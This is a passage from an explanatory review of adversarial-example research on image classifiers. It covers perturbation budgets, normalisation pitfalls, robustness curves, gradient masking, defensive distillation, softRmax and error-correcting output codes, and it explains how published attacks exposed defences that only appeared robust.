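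The researchers made such examples in two ways. An automatic method took a test digit, searched for the closest image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and used that image to guide the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

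| ℓ∞ budget | New label after automatic change | New label after change by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0% | – |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A classifier that agreed with people about every image would change its answer on all the digits that people relabelled, and the usual test would count each change as a failure. If the sample is typical, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 could be no higher than about 79%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 89.3% under their strongest attack at that budget, so it does better on the usual measure than a classifier that always agrees with people.

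The problem is worse at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any change of that size. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change turns the picture into a different digit. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, the labels matched 12% of the time.

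Training for robustness made this failure more common. Among the digits that people relabelled after a perturbation of size 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. Training with smaller perturbations reduces the effect, but even networks trained at less than 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

The size is hard to choose because no norm measures what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, although random noise with the same norm is invisible. A classifier that ignores all changes of this size will miss the pineapple, and one that reacts to some of them may react to the wrong ones. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that finding a distance that does measure what a picture shows is as hard as solving the classification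 task itself, because one could then label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 looks safer than the usual one for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 blended one class into another. Both are at least three times the usual budget. On ImageNet, they cite a case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. This case fits what Qin and colleagues saw at 16/255 and supports the move to 4/255.

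### Distances between classes, real attackers and comparability

The distance between images of different classes sets an upper limit on the perturbation size. If two such images are a distance d apart, an attacker with a budget of d/2 can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can classify that picture correctly for both. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such distance in the ℓ∞ norm as 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. Halving these gives limits of 0.44, 0.135 (about 34/255) and 0.035 (about 9/255), so a budget of 0.3 would make no sense for the traffic signs.

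This limit is too generous, however. It takes into account only pictures in the dataset. With a budget of 0.3, well below 0.44, people gave a fifth of the perturbed MNIST digits a different label. MNIST has another limit at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this limit to dismiss a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7.

Networks can do well against perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST because most pixels are already close to black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that if one rounds every pixel to black or white, an image and its attacked version at 0.3 differ in at most 6% of the pixels. Rounding thus removes most of the perturbation, and no equally simple step is known for ImageNet. Good results at 0.3 on MNIST don't make 0.3 the right limit, however.

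In a security setting, the budget should reflect what an attacker can do without being stopped. Studies of output layers rarely describe such a setting. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, comes closer. It found changes imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable at 16/255, and easy to detect at 32/255. This limit is still based on what people can see, and an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has no reason to stay within any of these budgets. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

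The main practical argument for the customary values is comparability. Because 8/255 is standard on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues can rank models from many papers in one table. The drawback is that researchers then build defences for the customary value. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network keeps 93.71% accuracy under PGD at 0.3 but only 0.02% at 0.4. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), retraining at a larger budget did not help, because adversarial training with PGD failed at every budget above 0.3.

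### Raw pixels and normalised pixels

The same number can mean different budgets, because many networks don't take raw pixels as input. Programmers often normalise images first by subtracting the mean pixel value μ of the training set and dividing by the standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Subtracting the mean shifts the original and the altered image equally, so it has no effect on the difference between them. Dividing by σ does affect it. A budget of ε′ in normalised units therefore equals a raw budget of

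ε = σ · ε′

On MNIST, σ is about 0.308, so an attack that changes the normalised values by up to 0.3 changes the raw pixels by up to 0.308 × 0.3 ≈ 0.092, less than a third of the usual 0.3. To allow the usual raw change, the tester would have to set the limit to about 0.97 in normalised units. On CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.25, so a limit of 0.05 in normalised units is 0.0125 in raw pixels, or roughly 3/255. A reader who mistook the 0.05 for a raw pixel value would think the limit was almost 13/255, well above the usual 8/255, when the attack is much weaker than usual.

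| | Budget as entered | If in raw pixels | If in normalised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77/255 | 0.092, or 24/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 13/255 | 0.0125, or 3/255 |

Programmers usually normalise the red, green and blue channels of colour images separately, so one normalised budget gives three slightly different raw ones. Normalisation also changes the valid pixel range. MNIST pixels, which have a mean of about 0.13, run from −0.42 to 2.82 after normalisation. An attack that still clips them to between 0 and 1 will distort the image and rule out many valid changes. Other networks rescale pixels to between −1 and 1, which doubles every difference, so a perturbation of 0.3 in those units is 0.15 in raw pixels.

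Khan and colleagues avoid these problems by converting each image back to raw pixels, applying the attack and both limits to those pixels, and normalising the result again. Many papers are less explicit. For example, the units are unclear in Brown and colleagues' work on a graph-based layer.

Even the early papers stated their budgets in different units. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their ImageNet budget as 0.007, which is one brightness level in the units of the network they attacked. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* used 0.3 both for raw MNIST pixels and for traffic-sign pixels divided by their standard deviation. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the traffic-sign budget was at most 0.15 in raw pixels. The paper still compares the two datasets at equal ε.

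### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting results for all perturbation budgets instead of choosing one. They plot the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified with a perturbation no larger than ε. Most later papers plot robust accuracy, the share that remains. The robust accuracy curve starts at natural accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

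A measured curve that rises is therefore a sign that the attack is failing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one network's accuracy rose from 0 at a perturbation size of 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which exposes the same kind of failure. The distances from a minimum-distance attack such as Carlini-Wagner give the whole curve at once.

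Two curves can cross, as those of classifiers A and B did in the previous section, and the choice of budget then decides the winner. Risse and colleagues found this in small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how they were trained. Their results, converted here from error to accuracy, are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
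| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first among the four robust methods at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that reported only one of these budgets could mislead readers even if its results were accurate. Risse and colleagues examined 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 used a single budget and only 5 examined a wide range.

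Two curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier makes fewer errors at every budget on one list and the second makes fewer at every budget on the other. The construction staggers the distances from the images to each classifier's decision boundary. As ε grows, the first classifier misclassifies one image, then the second misclassifies two, then the first misclassifies two more, and the pattern continues. The error counts go from 1–0 to 1–2 to 3–2 to 3–4, so the classifier with fewer errors changes at each step.

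The choice of norm can also change the ranking of classifiers. Göpfert and colleagues showed that switching norms only stretches the curve of a two-class linear classifier. In the three-pixel example from the previous section, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1.63 times the ℓ∞ distance for every image. But this factor depends on the weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in the other. If the boundary is curved, switching norms can also change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve drops all at once at ε = 1, while the ℓ∞ curve drops in steps.

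Which output layer is more accurate can also depend on the budget. Khan and colleagues plot accuracy at 41 budgets on MNIST and 35 on each of their colour datasets. On Imagenette, with a feature extractor trained to limit how far small image changes move the features, the prototype layer leads under FGSM only from a budget of about 0.016, which is very close to 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

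## How can an output layer block an attack without making the classifier robust?

FGSM and PGD fail when the loss gradient is exactly zero or points the wrong way, even if the decision boundary is close to the input. An output layer can cause either problem, by design or by accident.

### Why a confident network has almost no gradient

To see how the cross-entropy loss, L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), changes with a single logit zᵢ, take its two terms separately. The first contributes −1 if i is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pᵢ. So

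∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − oᵢ

where oᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others (a "one-hot" label). In the toy example with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for ship, the gradient for a cat picture is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09).

As the network becomes more confident in the correct class, every entry of the gradient shrinks towards zero. With two classes and a gap of m between their logits, both entries have size 1/(1 + eᵐ), or roughly e⁻ᵐ. Because FGSM and PGD use only the sign, this matters only when the entries round to zero, as they can in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use:

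| Logit gap | Exact size of both entries | Wrong class, 32-bit | Correct class, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 104 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. The exponential e⁻ᵐ falls below that half when the gap m reaches about 104. At larger gaps the whole gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack doesn't change any pixel. Published limits vary slightly with the definition. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives 103.28, the gap at which e⁻ᵐ drops below the smallest positive number itself. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives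 about 88, the gap beyond which the format can't store e⁻ᵐ at full precision.

The entry for the correct class rounds to zero much earlier, at a gap of about 16.6. Standard software computes it as p_y − 1, and 32-bit numbers are much more widely spaced near 1 than near 0, so p_y rounds to exactly 1. Barron and colleagues study the harm this does in training, but it can also mislead an attacker. Suppose the correct class is cat, and brightening one pixel raises the cat logit by 3 per unit and the dog logit by 1. The exact gradient is p_dog × (1 − 3), which is negative, so the attacker correctly darkens the pixel to close the gap. If the cat entry has rounded to zero, only p_dog × 1 remains, so the attacker brightens the pixel and widens the gap. Barron and colleagues fix this by computing the correct class's entry as minus the sum of the others, which works until those underflow as well.

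### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Multiplying the toy layer's logits by 200 erased the gradient without changing any prediction. The cat picture's logits have a gap of 1, so any factor above about 104 is enough. Ordinary training can also produce logits this large by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, classifiers trained on ballot marks often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and two of the architectures returned zero gradients.

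In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits made PGD much more effective, although all four versions classify every image identically.

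Yu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same defence and measured a natural accuracy of 81.3%. Under PGD with cross-entropy, accuracy was 79.1%. When they divided the logits at each step by the gap between the top two, so that the gap was always 1, accuracy fell to 40.2%. A much longer combination of attacks reduced it to 39.8%. About half of the apparent robustness therefore came from masking, but the rest survived every attack in the comparison, so a defence can mask its gradients and still be partly robust.

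This was an extreme case, since rescaling lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 to 3 percentage points for the other 14 CIFAR-10 defences in the same ℓ∞ comparison. Yu and colleagues attribute the attack's improvement to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class, which could explain some of the improvement.

Another remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio:

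−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the toy logits (2, 1, 0) the ratio is −1/2, and for (400, 200, 0) it is −200/400, again −1/2. Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits grows with the scale, but its sign does not change, so a sign attack can still find the direction after ordinary rescaling. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy under a self-adjusting version of PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the difference of logits and 48.5% with the ratio.

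### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind modifies softmax with a constant T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high T makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation uses it in four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each training image, for example 80% seven and 20% one.
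3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

*Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the original aim as a smoother network, whose output changes little when the image changes a little. But training divides the logits by T, and the network can compensate by making them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When T returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided. For a network trained at T = 100, a gap between logits that was 5 after division becomes 500, far beyond the point of underflow.

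Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence with small changes to an existing attack that alters a few pixels at a time. The original attack had failed because it gave every logit equal importance; underflow could not explain the failure, since the attack works from the logits. It would reject a pixel that helped the target class if the same pixel raised another class's logit from −100 to −80, although that class's probability would still be practically zero. Carlini and Wagner used the gradient of the probabilities instead, dividing the logits by T first to keep it from vanishing. Success on MNIST rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 pixels changed per image. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, with about 45 pixels changed.

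Carlini and Wagner later ran their logit-based attack on networks distilled at temperatures (T) from 1 to 100. The older attack's success fell steeply as T rose, but the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example found by the new attack was almost uncorrelated with T (−0.05). They also made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and used them unchanged on a distilled one. Almost all worked once the attack pushed the target class's logit far enough above the others (κ = 40, compared with 20 for transfer between two ordinary networks). Distillation therefore failed against both logit-based and transferred attacks, and breaking it did not require a gradient-free attack.

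FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the attacker divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Other attacks find adversarial examples for these networks, so a lack of such examples cannot be the reason.

Distillation is also weak against targeted attacks, in which the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The gradient entry for t is p_t − 1, which gets closer to −1 as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so greater confidence gives the attacker a stronger gradient. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that attacks older and simpler than Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation.

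### Sigmoid and tanh on the logits

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, try to close this gap. They squeeze each logit with a sigmoid (to between 0 and 1) or tanh (to between −1 and 1), then apply softmax. As in distillation, they divide the logits by a high temperature during training (20 for MNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10) and drop it afterwards.

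With the sigmoid s, each logit's contribution to the gradient gains a factor:

(pᵢ − oᵢ) · sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) · ∇zᵢ

Training pushes s towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and dropping the temperature pushes it further. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero at both ends, so the gradient vanishes for targeted and untargeted attacks alike. This happens even though the classifier never looks confident. With one sigmoid output at 1 and nine at 0, the top probability is e/(e + 9), or 0.23. The authors openly describe the effect as masking the gradients, and their results look spectacular. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack broke:

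| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | MNIST, tanh | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-10, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.1% | 2.2% | 0.12% | 80.6% | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 98.2% | 2.7% | 0.08% | 96.8% | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| Iterative FGSM, targeted | 90.1% | 77.8% | 0.04% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 99.96% | 0.11% | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |

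The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.2 for MNIST and 6/255 for CIFAR-10, and Carlini-Wagner has a comparable ℓ2 budget. The distilled columns confirm the weakness to targeted attacks. On MNIST, attacks targeting the class "2" succeeded on 77.8% of images, while untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, succeeded on 2.7%. Every image that a targeted attack turns into a "2" is also misclassified, so the untargeted attacks must have failed to find adversarial images that exist.

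The tanh results also show signs of a failing attack. FGSM did better than iterative FGSM at every budget on both the tanh and sigmoid networks. On MNIST, doubling the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced FGSM's success rate against the tanh network from 0.38% to 0.12%.

Sigmoid and tanh both preserve order, so the largest logit gives the largest output. An attacker can therefore remove the extra function and attack the logits directly. Apart from rounding effects, an image that fools the stripped network also fools the full one. Tuna and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use the model as it is, and did not try this. The failure of their Carlini-Wagner attack is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack on the squeezed outputs has the same vanishing factor in its gradient. They also ran no transferred or gradient-free attacks, although their survey of attacks includes Square Attack,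 which needs no gradients and which they note can break masking defences. Their experiments do not show whether the new layer moved the decision boundaries.

### softRmax and the case for less confident outputs

Some researchers argue that smoother or less confident outputs bring real robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that networks trained at a high temperature resist PGD well, and attributes this to gradients that are small and have no clear direction. Such gradients explain why PGD would have trouble finding adversarial examples, but not why those examples would be further from the original images.

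Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, make a more developed case. They replace softmax with a function they call softRmax:

pᵢ = (1/dᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the list of logits to the point eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The nearest of these points is always the one for the largest logit, so softRmax picks the same class as softmax would from the same logits. For the toy logits (2, 1, 0), softRmax gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If the logits are multiplied by 200, softmax gives the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, but softRmax gives each class about a third.

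Wang and Loog give two reasons why this should help:

- **A larger margin.** A network with softmax can lower its training loss by inflating its weights, which makes it more confident without moving the boundary. With softRmax the logits have to stay near the points eᵢ, so the network has to move the boundary away from the training images instead.
- **Uncertainty far from the data.** The loss also rises when the logits move away from all the points eᵢ. A gradient attack may push an image in that direction, where the classifier becomes unsure but still returns the correct class.

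They tested the idea on naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in this function:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unaltered | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | Iterative FGSM, 0.1 | Iterative FGSM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.3% | 17.6% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| softRmax | 80.3% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 44.3% | 18.1% |

The paper does not state the pixel scale of these budgets. If they are in raw pixels, 0.1 would be about 26/255, more than three times the usual budget. An accuracy of 44% would then be surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training.

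The larger margin, if it exists, would be real robustness. The other argument describes an attack that fails because its loss steers it away from adversarial examples. Suppose there are ten classes and the image belongs to class 1. If its logits are (5, 0, 0, …, 0), it is classified correctly by a wide margin, yet the softRmax loss is 1.88. If they are (0.45, 0.55, 0, …, 0), it is misclassified, but the loss is only 1.74. An attacker who maximises this loss would prefer the first point, where the attack has failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such losses inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser may miss adversarial examples. The largest other logit minus the logit of class 1 ranks the two points correctly, at −5 and +0.1.

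Wang and Loog deny that this is gradient masking, arguing that the loss surface is smooth but has a different shape. They ran iterative FGSM with many more steps and found that accuracy levelled off well above softmax's. Extra steps can help an attack that gets stuck, but they don't correct one that is moving in the wrong direction. In their formula, the step size is also the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel that starts in the wrong direction can never reach the opposite edge of its range.

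They also ran two attacks on MNIST that do not use the defended network's gradient. One transfers images from a substitute network trained to imitate it. The other shifts each pixel by ε towards the average image of the target class and away from that of the correct class. Averaged over the ten classes, the accuracies were:

| Targeted attack on MNIST | Softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient | 10.9% | 52.0% |
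| Transferred from a substitute | 33.4% | 62.6% |
| Towards the average image | 25.0% | 47.8% |

The average-image attack ignores the network, so it is, as expected, much weaker than the white-box attack against softmax. Against softRmax, it is stronger than the white-box attack in eight of the ten classes. This is evidence that Wang and Loog's white-box attack fails to find adversarial examples that a crude method can find. They take the result as proof that uncertainty far from the data adds robustness, but it is weaker evidence for that.

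The last row is some evidence that part of softRmax's gain may be real. The average-image attack applies the same change to both networks, so masking cannot affect it, and softRmax still leads by 23 points. An attack on the logits, such as Carlini-Wagner, would be the natural way to find out how much of the gain is real, but Wang and Loog did not run one.

### The symptoms of masking

Each of the usual symptoms is a result that could not occur if the white-box attack were working properly:

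- **One step beats many.** A multi-step attack can reach any point that a single step can, so it should do at least as well.
- **A huge budget leaves accuracy above zero.** A full robustness curve exposes this failure.
- **Transferred or gradient-free attacks beat white-box ones.** An attacker who knows the network has more information and should not do worse.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) give an example of the last symptom in *Strength in Numbers*, where they averaged the probabilities of two naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks. The pair's accuracy was 38% under 20 steps of white-box PGD, but only 22% on adversarial images made in advance with other networks. With 500 steps of white-box PGD, it fell to 2%. In their best adversarially trained ensemble, they also removed each network's softmax and averaged the logits, to check whether the softmax was hiding gradients. Accuracy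 under their strongest attack fell from 49.7% to 48.7%, so saturation was not inflating the measured accuracy.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports the kind of results expected when an attack is not being blocked. It studies a classifier that assigns an image to the best-matching stored category. Adding PGD steps made the attack stronger up to about 20 steps, where its strength levelled off, and the white-box attack matched or beat the best black-box attacks overall.

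But a defence can pass these checks and still be weak. Grefenstette and colleagues point out that transferred attacks may fail just because the two networks differ too much. The substitute attack on softRmax was weaker than the white-box one, which looked reassuring, and only the average-image attack exposed the problem. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks adapted to them. One defence used an activation function built to destroy useful gradients, and two others, based on fixed class centres and on output codes, changed the output layer. In some cases a gradient-free attack worked better because the loss was too difficult to differentiate.

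## Do output layers with fixed class targets resist attack?

Layers with fixed class targets return the class whose target lies closest to the network's output. Designers hope that placing the targets far apart will force an attacker to change the image more to move the output from one target to another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke two defences of this kind, one with binary codewords as targets and the other with class centres.

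### How an error-correcting output code works

In an error-correcting output code, each class has a codeword of ones and zeros, and the network has one output per bit instead of one per class. The idea comes from telecommunications, where a sender adds redundant bits so the receiver can recover the message even if noise flips some bits. Dietterich and Bakiri applied it to classifiers in the early 1990s to improve ordinary accuracy. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) used it against adversarial attacks.

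Here is a seven-bit code for four classes, in which each bit stands for a yes-or-no question:

| | Cat? | Dog? | Ship? | Truck? | Animal? | Cat or ship? | Cat or truck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, which is 4 for every pair here. Suppose the picture shows a cat, but the "cat or ship?" output is wrongly 0. The result, 1000101, differs from the cat codeword in one position, from dog and truck in three, and from ship in five, so the classifier still returns cat. If "cat or truck?" is also wrong, the result differs from both cat and dog in two positions, so they tie. If "cat?" is wrong as well, the result is closest to dog, and the classifier returns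 dog.

A code with a minimum distance of θ can correct ⌊(θ − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits (the brackets mean rounding down), which is one bit in this case. The usual labels, with a single 1 for the correct class, are also a code, but their distance is only 2, so they can't correct any wrong bits. Plotkin's bound limits the minimum distance for M classes and N bits to ⌊(N/2) · M/(M − 1)⌋, so no seven-bit code for four classes can have a minimum distance above 4. For ten classes, Verma and Swami take their codewords from Hadamard matrices, in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. This gives a distance of 8 with 16 bits, which is at the limit, and 16 with 32 bits, which is just below it.

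The weakness of the scheme is that errors in different bits tend to occur together. To turn the cat into a dog, an attacker has to flip at least three of the four bits on which the two codewords differ. If each bit flipped independently with a probability of 20%, three or more would flip only 2.7% of the time. But for a picture that must be either a cat or a dog, all four bits distinguish between the same two animals. The outputs probably depend on the same ears and snout, so one perturbation can flip them all. If they always flipped together, all four would flip 20% of the time. Verma and Swami also acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. An attacker can search for one that flips several bits.

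*Error-Correcting Neural Network* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2019) gives an extreme example with three classes and four bits. The last two columns of its code are exact opposites, 1-0-0 and 0-1-1. Both separate the first class from the other two, so an adversarial image that fools one of these outputs will tend to fool the other.

### The argument from distance

Verma and Swami write their codewords with +1 and −1. They squash each output with tanh, which keeps it between those values, and give class k the probability

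pₖ = max(Cₖ · tanh(z), 0) / Σᵢ max(Cᵢ · tanh(z), 0)

where Cₖ is the codeword and z the list of outputs. The dot product is largest for the codeword that best matches the outputs.

Their main argument concerns how far the outputs must move. A small image change δx moves the outputs by about J·δx, where J, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. Therefore

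‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a change. Codewords that are further apart require a larger δz. If ‖J‖ stays the same, they also require a larger δx. Verma and Swami say that they found ‖J‖ to be similar for softmax and for codes on several datasets.

Whether ‖J‖ stays the same as the code gets longer depends on how the bits are related. If the gradients of the N outputs each have length g and are all at right angles to one another, ‖J‖ is g for any N. The distance between Hadamard codewords grows with √N, so the necessary perturbation grows too. If the gradients instead all lie along the same line, ‖J‖ is g√N, which grows as fast as the distance and cancels the gain. A longer code therefore helps only to the extent that its bits respond to different changes in the image.

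Even that is not always enough in the ℓ∞ norm. If each bit depends on a separate set of pixels, the attacker can change all the sets at once, so flipping several bits takes no larger a budget than flipping the hardest of them. The necessary ℓ∞ budget rises only if a change that helps to flip one bit makes another harder to flip.

Verma and Swami also argue that their formula makes confident wrong answers harder to force. Softmax gives two classes similar probabilities only where their logits are almost equal, which is a thin slice of the possible outputs. Their formula gives similar probabilities over much larger regions, so an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer has to move several outputs together. But an attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, even with low confidence.

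To make the bits less correlated, Verma and Swami split the code between four separately trained networks, each producing a quarter of the bits.

### From 57.4% to under 5%

These are their main CIFAR-10 results, with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison:

| Output layer | Networks | Natural accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 86.4% | 7.0% |
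| 16-bit code | 1 | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| 16-bit code | 4 | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code | 4 | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code | 4 | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Softmax, adversarially trained | 1 | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The 32-bit version, which used no adversarial training, appeared to beat adversarial training by ten points. Nearly all of its gain in accuracy under attack came with the split into four networks. On a single network, the new output layer raised that accuracy only from 7.0% to 9.9%. Verma and Swami did not test four networks with ordinary labels. Their nearest comparison, two networks that share the ten usual labels, scored 10.0%. On MNIST, the code made more difference to a single network, which scored 42.1% with the code and 8.2% with softmax at ε = 0.3.

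Verma and Swami report almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every MNIST image the same grey. This result led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect masked gradients. Verma and Swami had concluded from the same curve that the gradients were not masked, because accuracy fell close to zero at still larger budgets.

The cause was in the program code. It passed each output through a sigmoid, took the logarithm of the combined result and fed it into softmax, and the cross-entropy loss of the attack then took another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable, and saturated outputs hide the gradient, as they do in defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the 57.4% model in two stages:

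1. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the version they attacked, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%.
2. They ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success if any of the 100 steps produced an adversarial example. Accuracy fell below 5%.

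Removing the tanh squashing step can change which class comes first here, unlike in the defence of Tuna and colleagues. Suppose the codewords for cat and dog are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), and the raw outputs are (−1, −1, 5). Their sum is 3, which favours cat. After tanh they are about (−0.76, −0.76, 1), and their sum is −0.52, which favours dog. An attacker can use the simplified network to search for adversarial images but has to check them on the full one.

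### Attacks on the bits, and attacks without gradients

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, took on the harder task of forcing a chosen wrong class. Their attack looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂ − λ · min(2t₁z₁, 2t₂z₂, …, 2t_Nz_N, c)

Here t is the codeword of the target class, written with +1 and −1, so tᵢzᵢ is positive when output i has the sign the attacker wants. The minimum selects the output furthest from its target, and the attack concentrates on that output until another is further away. The constant c sets how far past zero each output should go, and a search finds a suitable λ, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

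They tested 300 images from each of three datasets. The coded networks had one branch per bit, and the branches shared their first six layers. The table gives each attack's success rate at its strongest setting:

| | New attack, code | Carlini-Wagner adapted to the code | Carlini-Wagner, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
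| MNIST | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78.0% |

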